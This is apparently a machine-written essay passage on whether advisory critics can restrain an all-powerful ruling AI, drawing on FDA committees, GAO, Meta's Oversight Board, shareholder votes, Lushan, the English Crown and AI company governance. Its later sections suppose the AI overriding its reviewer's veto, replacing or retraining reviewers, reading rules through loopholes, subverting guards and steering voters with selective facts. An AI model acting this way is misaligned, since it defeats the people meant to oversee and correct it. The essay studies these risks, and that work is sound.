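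A decision-maker who may ignore advice can also stop asking for it. The FDA held 50 advisory committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, while its rate of agreement hardly changed. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites figures from the investment bank Jefferies showing that the FDA held seven meetings that year and went against three of the votes, compared with a disagreement rate of 16% over the previous five years. Seven votes are too few to show a trend. The FDA's decision that September, by Jefferies' account, to phase out committees for individual drugs may matter more. The head of its drug center had called them redundant. Committees that don't meet record no objections, so in d × a × e, *d* can fall while *a* stays high.

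### Auditors with a legislature behind them

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It can't make agencies adopt its recommendations, but GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for the 2025 fiscal year states that 77% of its recommendations were implemented within five years. GAO had previously measured implementation after four years, and that rate fell from 77% in 2020 to 70% in 2024. The increase in 2025 may therefore be due more to the extra year than to greater cooperation from agencies.

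GAO writes the recommendations and judges whether agencies have carried them out. Its auditors ask for documents as proof, but they may still prefer to recommend changes that an agency can be persuaded to make. Some agencies delay carrying out recommendations. Legis1 reported that NASA made no progress in a year on four that GAO considered a priority, including one about disclosing the costs of the Artemis moon program.

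An agency that ignores GAO still has to answer to Congress, which sets its budget. In May 2024, GAO reported that the Navy had started building a new class of frigate before finishing the design. The following March, Congress gave the program about $1 billion less than the Navy had requested, which was the price of one ship. GAO devotes 96% of its audit resources to work that Congress requested or required, so agencies know that Congress will read the results.

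GAO also advises Congress, and it has nobody to turn to if Congress ignores it. It has made more than 1,150 recommendations to Congress since 2000, and nearly a quarter were unresolved in April 2026, according to FEDmanager's *GAO*. The resolved share, roughly three-quarters, is about the same as among agencies, although Congress had up to 26 years rather than five. This is modest evidence for the second view, since Congress has no reason to fear its own auditors. But Congress asks for most of GAO's work, which suggests it already wanted advice on those subjects, and its members have to fear voters who read about waste.

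### One board with two kinds of power

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board both binding and advisory authority. The board's members come from outside the company and review its decisions about what users may post. Their rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but they can only recommend changes to its general rules, and Meta must reply publicly to those recommendations within 60 days (Oversight Board, *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*).

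In 2023 the board used both powers in one case. Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, had threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video, and Meta had left it up because it considered the video newsworthy. The board ruled that the video had to come down, and Meta removed it. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, and Meta refused.

The board, the company and the evidence were the same, so this case comes unusually close to a direct comparison between binding and advisory criticism. The comparison is imperfect because suspending a head of government would have caused Meta far more trouble than removing one video. This difference in stakes applies to the arrangement as a whole. There is no publicly known case of Meta refusing to carry out a ruling on a post, but one post among billions matters little to it, and the boss in Aghion and Tirole's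 model likewise delegates the decisions that matter least to her.

Meta's record on recommendations is better than the Hun Sen case suggests. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts implementation or progress on 74% of more than 300 recommendations since January 2021, and the board requires proof from Meta. A later report on the board's first five years put the figure at 75%, which Social Media Today described as the share of recommendations that Meta had implemented. But recommendations in progress may be far from complete. Meta listed 73 recommendations about its policies and their enforcement in the appendix to its report for the second half of 2025. It had completed 13, was working on 47, treated 12 as long-term projects and planned no further updates on one. The list omits most of the recommendations Meta had dealt with earlier, so these numbers don't give an overall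 rate.

Some of the advice has changed what Meta does. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, credits the board with more specific notices to users whose posts Meta removes after a government complaint. But Meta also writes the rules that the board applies. In January 2025, Meta announced it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized the haste of these changes but could not block them. A climate reviewer in this position could ground a single aircraft, but the ruling AI could then change the rules for flights.

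### Majorities that cannot bind

Shareholders of an American company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting, for example to make every director stand for election each year. Under state law, directors manage a company, so most of these proposals can only be recommendations, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains.

Boards used to reject most of the proposals that shareholders passed. *Board of directors' responsiveness to shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010) tracked 620 proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004. The share that boards carried out nearly doubled after 2002, following accounting scandals at Enron and other companies that drew attention to boards, but only to just over 40%, according to an earlier version by Ertimur and Stubben. Boards' responses depended on the size of the majority, the proposer's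 influence and the kind of change requested, but did not seem to depend on conventional measures of how well a company was governed. Boards seem to have responded more to pressure than to argument, although a large majority may also be a good argument for a proposal.

Shareholders and companies give different figures for more recent proposals. PRI, a UN-supported investor network, surveyed both groups about 78 proposals that won majorities in 2022. The shareholders who filed them thought companies were fully carrying out 23% and partly carrying out another 14%, while the companies put the total at about half. At the machinery maker Caterpillar, 96.5% of the votes backed a report on long-term emissions targets. Caterpillar considered the matter fully dealt with, but the proposal's sponsor thought the company had taken no action. The shareholders' figures are probably too low, because one person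 who had filed many of the proposals never checked what happened to them, and the survey took place within a year of the votes.

Refusing to carry out a proposal that won a majority of the shareholder vote can affect a director's career. Ertimur and Stubben found that outside directors who carried out such a proposal were about one-fifth less likely to lose their seats, and less likely to lose seats on other boards. But few directors lose a vote. Boardroom Alpha (2026), a data company, had tracked 8,167 votes on individual directors that year, and only 18 directors had received less than half the votes. Under most companies' rules, even those directors only have to offer to resign.

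Levit and Malenko's model gives a reason to doubt that such votes convey much when managers and shareholders want different things. Even so, winning one makes a difference. In *The Vote Is Cast* (2012), the economists Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Gine and Maria Guadalupe compared corporate governance proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, much as Marx and colleagues compared close elections. Share prices rose when a proposal passed, which suggests that investors didn't expect boards to ignore it.

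The rules behind these votes are changing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, used to judge whether a company could leave a proposal off the ballot, but its staff stopped doing so for most proposals in November 2025. Companies tried to exclude 26% of proposals in the first half of 2026, down from 42% a year earlier. Tonello (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, suggests that some companies feared lawsuits because they could no longer point to the regulator's approval. But the 2024 figure was 27%, so 2025 may have been an unusual year. Of 622 proposals, 398 came to a vote and 30 won a majority.

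In September 2026 the SEC (2026) went further and proposed repealing Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put shareholders' proposals on the ballot. It argued that the rule exceeds its legal authority and that state law and each company's own documents should settle the question. The proposal was not yet final in December, when the shareholder advocate James McRitchie was asking Congress to oppose it. His *Lobby Day* (McRitchie 2026) provides talking points for the campaign. Large investors have also become more cautious. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that many changed how they deal with managers after the SEC suggested in 2025 that pressing a company too hard could bring stricter disclosure requirements. If boards now ignore more majority votes, that would suggest that they had been responding to pressure.

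### The power behind the advice

All these advisers are backed by some form of pressure. GAO has the support of Congress, and shareholders can vote against directors or sell their shares. If Meta ignored its Oversight Board, it could face criticism in the press, and governments might regulate it more strictly. The FDA's advisers meet in public, so when the agency overrules them, doctors, insurers and members of Congress know about it.

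In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers had voted almost unanimously that the evidence was too weak. The FDA was free to disregard their vote. Congress opened an investigation. Medicare, the public insurer that covers most of the likely patients, was not bound by the FDA's decision and refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Biogen, the drug's maker, gave it up in 2024.

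This makes the success of advisory bodies hard to interpret. Suppose that a decision-maker finds a recommendation convincing with probability *a*, and that if it is not convinced, outside pressure makes it comply anyway with probability *t*. The share of recommendations that it follows is then

a + (1 − a) × t

Compliance rates alone don't determine *a*, the share of recommendations that agencies find convincing. GAO's 77% could mean that agencies find 77% convincing and pressure adds nothing, that they find 40% convincing and give way on about 62% of the others, or that they find none convincing and comply only to protect their budgets. Under a singleton, *t*, the share of unconvincing recommendations on which they give way, would be zero, and the compliance rate would fall to *a*.

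Testing whether criticism alone corrects errors would require removing the outside power and keeping the critics. Nobody has deliberately done this with a government, but laboratory experiments do it on a small scale, and a few rulers have come close.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Critics in laboratory experiments have no voters or legislature behind them, so they can influence a decision only through their arguments. Many experiments have used a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a plan regardless of their own opinion of it. Charles Schwenk (1990) pooled the results in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticized an expert's plan than when they received the plan without criticism. The evidence was weaker for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also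 has to propose a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

Schwenk compared having an assigned critic with having none. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned critics with people who really disagreed. One of their papers, *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, tested three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one the group knew agreed with the assigned position, and one the group knew disagreed with it. Sincere dissenters stimulated better thinking than any of the three, including the advocates who believed what they were saying, so the assignment itself seems to have weakened the effect. Nemeth and colleagues also found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think up more arguments for the view they already held.

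A possible explanation is that an assigned objection carries little information. If the ruling AI has told a reviewer to object to every plan, it learns nothing from the fact that the reviewer objects to the climate plan, and only the content of the objection can help. A sincere dissenter could have stayed silent, so the choice to object is itself evidence against the plan. To get the same benefit, the AI would have to let its reviewers approve plans as well as oppose them.

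These experiments support the second view because they show that criticism can improve decisions without any power behind it. But the participants had little at stake, since their careers did not depend on the plan, and they could not punish the critic. Nemeth's experiments also measured how people thought, so they do not show that a ruler would cancel a project in response to criticism.

### Lushan

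In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China within a few years. The Communist Party moved peasants into huge communes and had them smelt steel in backyard furnaces. Local officials, anxious to please, reported impossibly large harvests, and the state took a share of grain based on those reports.

Mao learned fairly early that the campaign was going wrong. In the winter of 1958 and the following spring, he complained about false reports and supported a partial retreat. When the party's leaders met at Lushan in July 1959, they expected to keep correcting the campaign's excesses.

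Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, had recently visited his home province of Hunan and talked to hungry villagers. On July 14 he sent Mao a private letter. It first praised the campaign's achievements, then criticized the exaggerated figures, the waste of labor and materials on useless steel, and what Peng called petty-bourgeois fanaticism. Mao had the letter printed and handed round. On July 23 he attacked its criticisms before the assembled leaders and told them that if the army would not follow him, he would go to the countryside and raise another.

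The other leaders had to choose between the two men, and nearly all chose Mao. The party condemned Peng and three supporters as an anti-party clique, and Peng lost his ministry in September. The party then branded more than three million people "right opportunists" in a nationwide campaign. Officials who had been closing the communal canteens reopened them. The state collected more grain in 1959 than the year before, although the harvest was smaller. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimates in *Tombstone* that 36 million people starved to death between 1958 and 1962, and other estimates range from about 15 million to 45 million.

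Hunger eventually forced the retreat. By late 1960 the harvest was more than a quarter below its 1958 level, and the largest cities were close to running out of grain. In November the party issued emergency orders that let peasants farm small private plots again. In 1961 it began importing millions of tons of grain, mainly from Canada and Australia, and gave up the canteens. Mao accepted some of the blame at a conference of 7,000 officials in early 1962. But he did not forgive Peng, who died in 1974 after years of imprisonment and beatings. The party cleared Peng's name in 1978, two years after Mao's death.

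The party's Central Committee met at Lushan in August and, under the party's rules, had the authority to overrule Mao. Instead it voted to condemn Peng. A decision right is of little use if the people who hold it are afraid to exercise it or owe their positions to the person they would have to overrule. This is why Madison cared so much about appointments and pay.

Of all these cases, Lushan comes closest to criticism with no outside power behind it. No election was due, newspapers printed what the party wanted and few people could leave. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that a free press and an opposition would have made it politically impossible to let such a famine continue. China did have foreign rivals, but they made Peng's position worse. He had just returned from a tour of the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev criticized communes in public during the meeting,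 so Mao could suspect Peng of working with Moscow. Foreign countries were more useful later, when China could buy grain from them, an option that a world ruler who caused a famine would not have.

Supporters of the second view can fairly reply that Mao reacted in a very human way. He had accepted similar criticism a few months earlier, when it came in reports he had requested and seemed to leave his authority intact, but he saw Peng's letter as a challenge. A ruling AI with no rivals might not see challenges everywhere. The case is also famous because it ended in disaster. Historians write much less about unchecked rulers who quietly take good advice, so nobody can estimate *a* from a list of famous refusals.

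### Whether the overruled advice was right

A center should reject bad advice, so the refusals count against advisory criticism only if the critics were right. Peng was right that the harvest figures were false and that much of the backyard steel was unusable. These were errors of fact, which should be the easier kind to correct. He never asked Mao to give up the communes or rapid industrialization.

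The FDA's record is much more mixed. The committee voted to wait for the results of a larger trial of the cancer drug selinexor, but the FDA approved the drug in 2019 without waiting. The trial then succeeded, so the delay would have kept a useful drug from patients. The committee had also voted to wait on olaparib, a drug for ovarian cancer, but the FDA approved it in 2014 for women who had already had at least three rounds of chemotherapy. Later trials showed that olaparib worked well in other groups of patients. But in 2022 its maker withdrew it for the original group, after another trial suggested that those women might die sooner on olaparib than on chemotherapy.

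Cuñat and colleagues estimated from close votes on governance proposals by shareholders that adopting one raised a company's value by about 2.8%. Boards that refused similar proposals were therefore probably turning down good advice, judged by share price, though the estimate is weak evidence about proposals on climate or pay. There is no comparable standard for judging the Oversight Board's advice, because whether Meta should have suspended Hun Sen depends on how one weighs free expression against the safety of his opponents.

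Sometimes the decision to overrule advisers prevents anyone from finding out whether they were right. When the FDA approved aducanumab against the advice of its advisory committee, it required Biogen to run another trial to test whether the drug helped patients. Biogen ended that trial early when it gave up the drug, so the trial never showed whether the committee had been right.

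## Whether a supreme center can give away power it cannot take back

At Lushan the Central Committee had the right to overrule Mao but did not dare to use it. In the AI experiments the critics' vetoes held, but only because the experimenters ran the program that enforced them. A ruling AI would have nobody above it to enforce a veto, so it might overrule a reviewer who grounded the aircraft if it badly wanted them to fly.

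### A promise not to overrule

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy concluded in 1999 that a boss only lends decision rights to subordinates, because he can always overturn their decisions. For example, he might promise to let the head of purchasing choose the company's suppliers. If he then overrules her, she will stop trusting him and stop working hard to find good suppliers. He therefore keeps his promise as long as its future value exceeds what he would gain by breaking it today.

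Suppose that keeping the promise is worth 1 to him in each period, and that he counts the next period 0.9 times as much as this one. The future is then worth

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

He lets her decision stand if overruling it would gain him 5, but overrules her if it would gain him 12. Informal delegation therefore works for everyday decisions but fails for the largest ones.

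A ruling AI that expected to last a million years might be far more patient than a human boss. If it counted the next period 0.99 times as much as this one, the future would be worth 99, and it would keep its promise even if it could gain 12 by breaking it. But this assumes breaking the promise brings a one-time gain. An irreversible change to the climate would affect every later period too, so a patient AI would also place more value on what it could gain by overruling the reviewer. The table shows both cases.

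| Weight of the next period | Largest one-time gain the promise survives | Largest permanent gain per period the promise survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.999 |

The last column never reaches 1. However patient the AI is, it will overrule the reviewer whenever it expects a permanent change to be worth more per period than the reviewer's trust.

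The AI would also make this comparison with its own estimates, so if a faulty climate model made the plan look worth 12, the AI would break its promise just as readily as if the plan really were worth 12. The reviewer's trust might also be worth very little to the AI, because it could replace a disillusioned reviewer with a copy saved before the quarrel.

Baker and colleagues considered how a firm could give up a decision for good by selling the division that makes it. The new owner can then go to court if the firm interferes. A singleton could not give up a decision this way, because any buyer would still be within its power.

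### How the English Crown became able to keep its word

Kings who borrowed money had a similar problem, since nobody could make them repay it. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year ended, he paid the interest but demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8% without asking the lenders, and did not repay them until 1628.

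North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked how the same Crown became a trusted borrower. They saw two ways for a ruler to make a promise believable, which were to build a reputation for keeping his word or to accept rules that leave him no room to break it. They thought reputation alone had very rarely worked, mainly because of war. A king whose survival is in doubt cares much less about being able to borrow in ten years. In the example of the boss, if the weight of the next period fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the future value of the promise would fall from 9 to 1. Medieval kings also tended to turn on their lenders once they had found new ones. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began lending on a larger scale.

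Parliament's first attempts to restrain the Crown by law did not last. In 1641 it abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court that had threatened people's property, and required regular parliaments. It then won a civil war and abolished the monarchy. But after the monarchy returned in 1660, the Crown used new charters for the towns that elected members of Parliament to disenfranchise much of the opposition. In the mid-1680s, only one of the 104 members elected by towns with new charters belonged to the Whigs, the main opposition party. A ruling AI that could not cancel its reviewers' veto might similarly change who the reviewers were.

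James II then turned on his own supporters, and they joined the opposition to remove him in the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Afterward, only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it could check how the government spent them. The king could no longer remove a judge without a criminal conviction or the agreement of both houses of Parliament. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. From 1694 the government borrowed through the Bank of England, which would have had to stop lending if the government had stopped paying.

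Lenders subscribed a third of the Bank's first loan on the first day and all of it within about two weeks. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 and £78 million in 1750, while prices hardly changed. Wartime need alone does not explain the increase, since the earlier Stuart kings had also wanted to borrow more and had needed threats to raise much smaller sums.

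North and Weingast concluded that the arrangement enforced itself for two reasons. Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, so a third had reason to believe it could dethrone him too. In return, the new king, William III, got the tax revenue he wanted to fight France. They also thought the opposition could hardly have won its first war against the Crown if the king had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did.

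A ruling AI would have neither reason. Nobody could dethrone it, and with no enemies to fight it would not need to borrow. The Crown kept its promise because it had never been supreme in the way a singleton would be. Even the removal of James II depended on a rival power, since William came to the throne at the head of a Dutch army.

However, nobody outside Parliament forced it to behave better than the kings had. North and Weingast explain its restraint partly by the number of parties that had to agree. The Crown had to propose any spending, the Commons had to grant the money, and the Lords had to assent. Independent courts also protected property. The government had lost the administrative machinery that earlier kings used to interfere with property, and many interests would have opposed rebuilding it. This supports the third view, because the parts of one government restrained one another.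 But these restraints on Parliament weakened in the later eighteenth century as the Crown lost power.

Historians disagree about how much the events of 1688 and 1689 achieved. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, argues for the "insignificance" of the Bill of Rights and contrasts North and Weingast's account with that of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought the new laws mostly summarized changes that had already happened. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, argues that the revolution mattered, though for partly different reasons. The dispute is relevant to writing a constitution for an AI because, if the English arrangement worked only after people had got used to it over generations, copying its rules into a new system might achieve much less.

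### Central banks

Most rich countries now let a central bank set interest rates without the government's approval. A government facing an election is tempted to cut rates to produce a brief boom. Businesses and workers who expect this raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets inflation without much of a boom. The government makes its promise of low inflation easier to believe by handing the decision to officials it cannot easily dismiss. As with the reviewer who chose the cut in the cheap-talk model, the stronger party gains by giving up control, but only if it does not take control back.

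US law protects the governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) from dismissal without cause. President Donald Trump repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and in August 2025 he tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook after accusing her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Firing her would have let him appoint someone more likely to agree with him. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he could not remove a governor without a clear cause. Associated Press' *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026) reports that the court did not define how far the Fed's independence extends, and that Trump promised to act again immediately. Cook kept her job while the case continued in the lower courts.

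On the same day, the court removed this kind of protection from the heads of other agencies. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, reports that the six conservative justices overturned a unanimous 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such officials from being fired without cause, a power the courts had accepted for 91 years. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, whom Trump had fired without giving a cause, although federal law required one.

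The Fed's independence survived by a single vote, and Congress could still repeal it. It also has support that an internal critic of a singleton would lack. If a president took control of interest rates, investors around the world could sell American bonds, which would raise the government's borrowing costs. Trump also relies on officials who expect to obey the courts. A ruling AI with machine officials would not have to worry about investors or disobedient staff.

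### Guardians at AI companies

Some AI companies have tried to give people outside management the power to stop them. Until 2025, the directors of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 they fired Sam Altman, reportedly in part over concerns about safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within days the board gave in and reinstated Altman, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

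The board could replace the person in charge, which is the strongest power a critic can have, and no owner could legally take that power away. The board failed because the employees could leave. The ability to leave is usually an outside check on a bad ruler, but here it protected the ruler from his critics.

The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors decided not to renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by American state pension funds followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights. It later spun off its whole ice cream business.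 Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Fried concludes the directors of both companies achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. Its nonprofit foundation now appoints every director of the company, and a foundation committee can veto decisions about safety. But nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, and Fried says Altman selected that board. Madison would have doubted that such a committee had a will of its own. The veto does have some outside backing, because an agreement with state attorneys general requires the foundation to focus on safety. Fried thinks OpenAI might ask them to change the agreement if its terms made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

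Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, and a special share lets them elect directors, at first one of five and eventually a majority. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They call this a failsafe. The required majority was to grow over time, as experience accumulated and the company's technology became more powerful.

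People who study the trust disagree about this provision. Fried thinks the arrangement could work because of it, since trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid acting recklessly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Both could be right, because if investors will remove trustees who go too far, the trustees will probably avoid the largest disputes, just as the boss's promise fails when 12 is at stake.

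Small details can also decide who has control. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board before the company sold shares to the public. The trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, but one of those seats was empty, which left three directors on each side. The chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could restore their majority by filling the seat. The trust's governing agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check how stockholders might dissolve the trust.

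Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company's stock market listing, describes a second center of power. The trust still elects a majority of the board, but a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single new share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute this share, and that it disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's own share has no expiry date. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the vote of the public shareholders.

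*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over the company's strategy or daily management, so they influence it mainly through the directors they choose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who get a special class of voting stock, agree with them. That makes the trust harder to overrule than if the founders could act alone, but the events at OpenAI suggest that employees may well take the founders' side in a crisis.

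Investors bought the shares even though the company had warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). English lenders in the 1690s insisted on restraints on the borrower before lending far smaller sums. Shareholders who dislike the founders' decisions can at least sell, and courts will enforce the rights they have.

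### A promise to pause

Anthropic had also made a promise that depended only on itself. From 2023, its safety policy committed it to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals carried on. Mowshowitz similarly reads its stock market filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI.

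Critics think Anthropic withdrew the promise just when it was about to matter. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it had warned against. The organizers cited the withdrawn commitments among their reasons, and more than 1,000 people had signed by late November.

The company announced the change, which is better than quietly ignoring the old policy. But it had written the policy itself, it judged whether its own safeguards were adequate, and it could change the rules when they became too burdensome. Like the boss, the company could break its own promise, and it had more to gain from doing so as the race became closer.

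Supporters of the second view could find this encouraging. The company withdrew its promise because of rivals, and a singleton would have none, so it could pause the climate plan for fifty years without anybody overtaking it. Having no rivals makes many promises easier to keep, but not a promise to respect a veto on something the AI itself wants to do.

### Preserving a delegation for a million years

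However, the technology that could make a singleton permanent might also make permanent any power it gives away. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution run by AI could preserve a detailed set of rules for millions of years by storing many copies in different places and correcting errors with the methods computers already use for data. The rules need not describe a fixed goal. The paper's examples include a rule that civilization must make its future decisions democratically and a rule to always do what a particular group of people would have wanted. An institution could even be set up so that only those people's decisions could change it. A rule that the aircraft stay on the ground while the reviewer objects seems no harder to store than these.

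An AI built around such a rule would not weigh it against other gains, as the boss in the example weighs his promise. He keeps his word only for the sake of the 9, so he breaks it when 12 is at stake. If respecting the veto is itself one of the AI's goals, a larger gain elsewhere need not lead it to override the reviewer. The AI would still be a singleton because it could override the reviewer, but it would reliably choose not to.

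This is the best answer I know to the objection that a supreme ruler cannot bind itself, but it depends on the makers getting part of the AI's goals right, when critics are supposed to protect people in case the makers got them wrong. It may at least be easier to build an AI that respects one veto than one that always wants the right climate. But in the example of the AI with a wrong sign in its formula, obedience to a shutdown order helped only if the AI could not avoid receiving the order. An AI with a flawed goal might obey the exact terms of the veto and still look for a way around it.

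The makers would also have to want the rule to last. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible with enough time and effort. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, and that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could not change later.

### Who holds the means of enforcement

Suppose the makers do not trust the ruling AI's goals and want the veto to hold even if the AI turns against it. They might fit every aircraft with a lock that only the reviewer can open. The AI could still build new aircraft without locks, unless someone else also controlled the factories, the mines that supply them and the machines that could build other factories.

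Storing many copies of a rule protects it from accidents. Finnveden and colleagues say that destroying all the copies would take either a worldwide catastrophe or intentional action. A ruling AI could take that action, since it alone would be able to act everywhere at once. They also expect a dominant institution to keep its position by building loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else's, and by watching anyone who might build a rival. These systems could protect the veto if they were loyal to it, but if they obey the ruling AI, it could use them to override the veto.

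The makers could divide the guards into ten groups, each loyal to the rule, so that the aircraft could fly despite the reviewer's objection only if all ten groups betrayed the rule. If each group had a 10% chance of betraying it in any century, and the groups' chances were independent, the chance that all ten would betray it in the same century would be one in ten billion. But if all ten were copies of one model, an argument that persuaded one group would probably persuade the others. The chance would then be close to 10% per century, and the veto would probably be gone within seven hundred years.

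Even small risks add up over the periods that lock-in is supposed to cover. A veto with a 1% chance of failing in each century has only a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a risk of about one in 100,000 per century. The guards would have to stop the ruling AI every time, because it could replace them after a single success. England's restraints on the Crown failed repeatedly in the seventeenth century, but people could rebuild them because no king had managed to disarm everybody else.

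If the guards could defeat the ruling AI, it would no longer be supreme, so somebody would have to divide the power before any one AI held all of it. An AI that was already supreme might agree to divide its power, but like a king disbanding his army, it could change its mind until the division was complete.

### Who decides what the rule means

A permanent rule can still lose its effect if the ruling AI decides what the rule means. The AI might conclude that balloons are not aircraft and use them to release the particles. It might retrain the reviewer until the reviewer stopped objecting, then insist that it was still the same reviewer. In the dispute over Lisa Cook, the parties accepted that the president needed cause to remove her but disagreed about what counted as cause and who could judge it.

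If the reviewer interpreted the rule instead, it could extend its own power. It might decide that factories affect the climate and demand a veto over them too. A third body could settle such disputes, as courts do, but then the ruling AI would have a reason to influence that body's members.

A singleton might be able to use judges of a kind no government has had. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing minds, and the makers could store digital copies of the people who wrote the rule and run them whenever its meaning was disputed. Neither the AI nor the reviewer could appoint these judges, cut their pay or gradually change their views.

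But somebody would still have to wake them, tell them what had happened and carry out their judgment. They would also understand the world less and less. If Madison woke today to decide whether the constitution covered AI, he would first need a long education, and whoever taught him would greatly influence his answer. An institution could avoid new questions by halting technological and social progress, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. The rule would then stay clear because the institution prevented anything its writers had not foreseen, but that seems to me a very large sacrifice for clarity.

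### When the entrenched critic is wrong

If the reviewer's veto is permanent, the reviewer's mistakes are permanent too. Suppose the reviewer objects to a plan that the ruling AI favors, and the reviewer is right with probability q. Carrying out a faulty plan would lose 500 units, and blocking a sound one would give up a gain of 10. A binding veto loses 10 × (1 − q) on average, while letting the AI overrule the reviewer loses 500 × q. The veto is better as long as q is above about 2%, so even a poor reviewer is worth having.

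The result changes if the ice sheet is close to its tipping point and the plan would save it. Blocking a sound plan might then also lose 500 units, and the reviewer would have to be right more than half the time. A reviewer that met this standard when it was built might not meet it ten thousand years later, because its values might drift if its makers let it keep learning, and its knowledge would become outdated if they didn't.

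The longest-lasting human arrangements deal with this by letting someone other than the ruler remove the critic who restrains him. After 1688 the king could not dismiss a judge by himself, but both houses of Parliament together could have one removed. Anthropic's founders need their employees' agreement to overrule the trust. For the climate reviewer, the equivalent might be a worldwide vote to replace it if it blocked a plan people needed.

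This would leave the people with the decision that mattered most, so the ruling AI would have a strong reason to influence them. It might not have to lie. An AI that controlled the news and understood each voter could choose which true facts each one saw, and the people might vote the reviewer out believing the idea was their own.

The makers could instead give the veto an expiry date, so that a mistaken reviewer could not block a plan forever. But the veto would then only delay a plan, and an AI that did not care about the monsoon could easily wait fifty years for it to expire.
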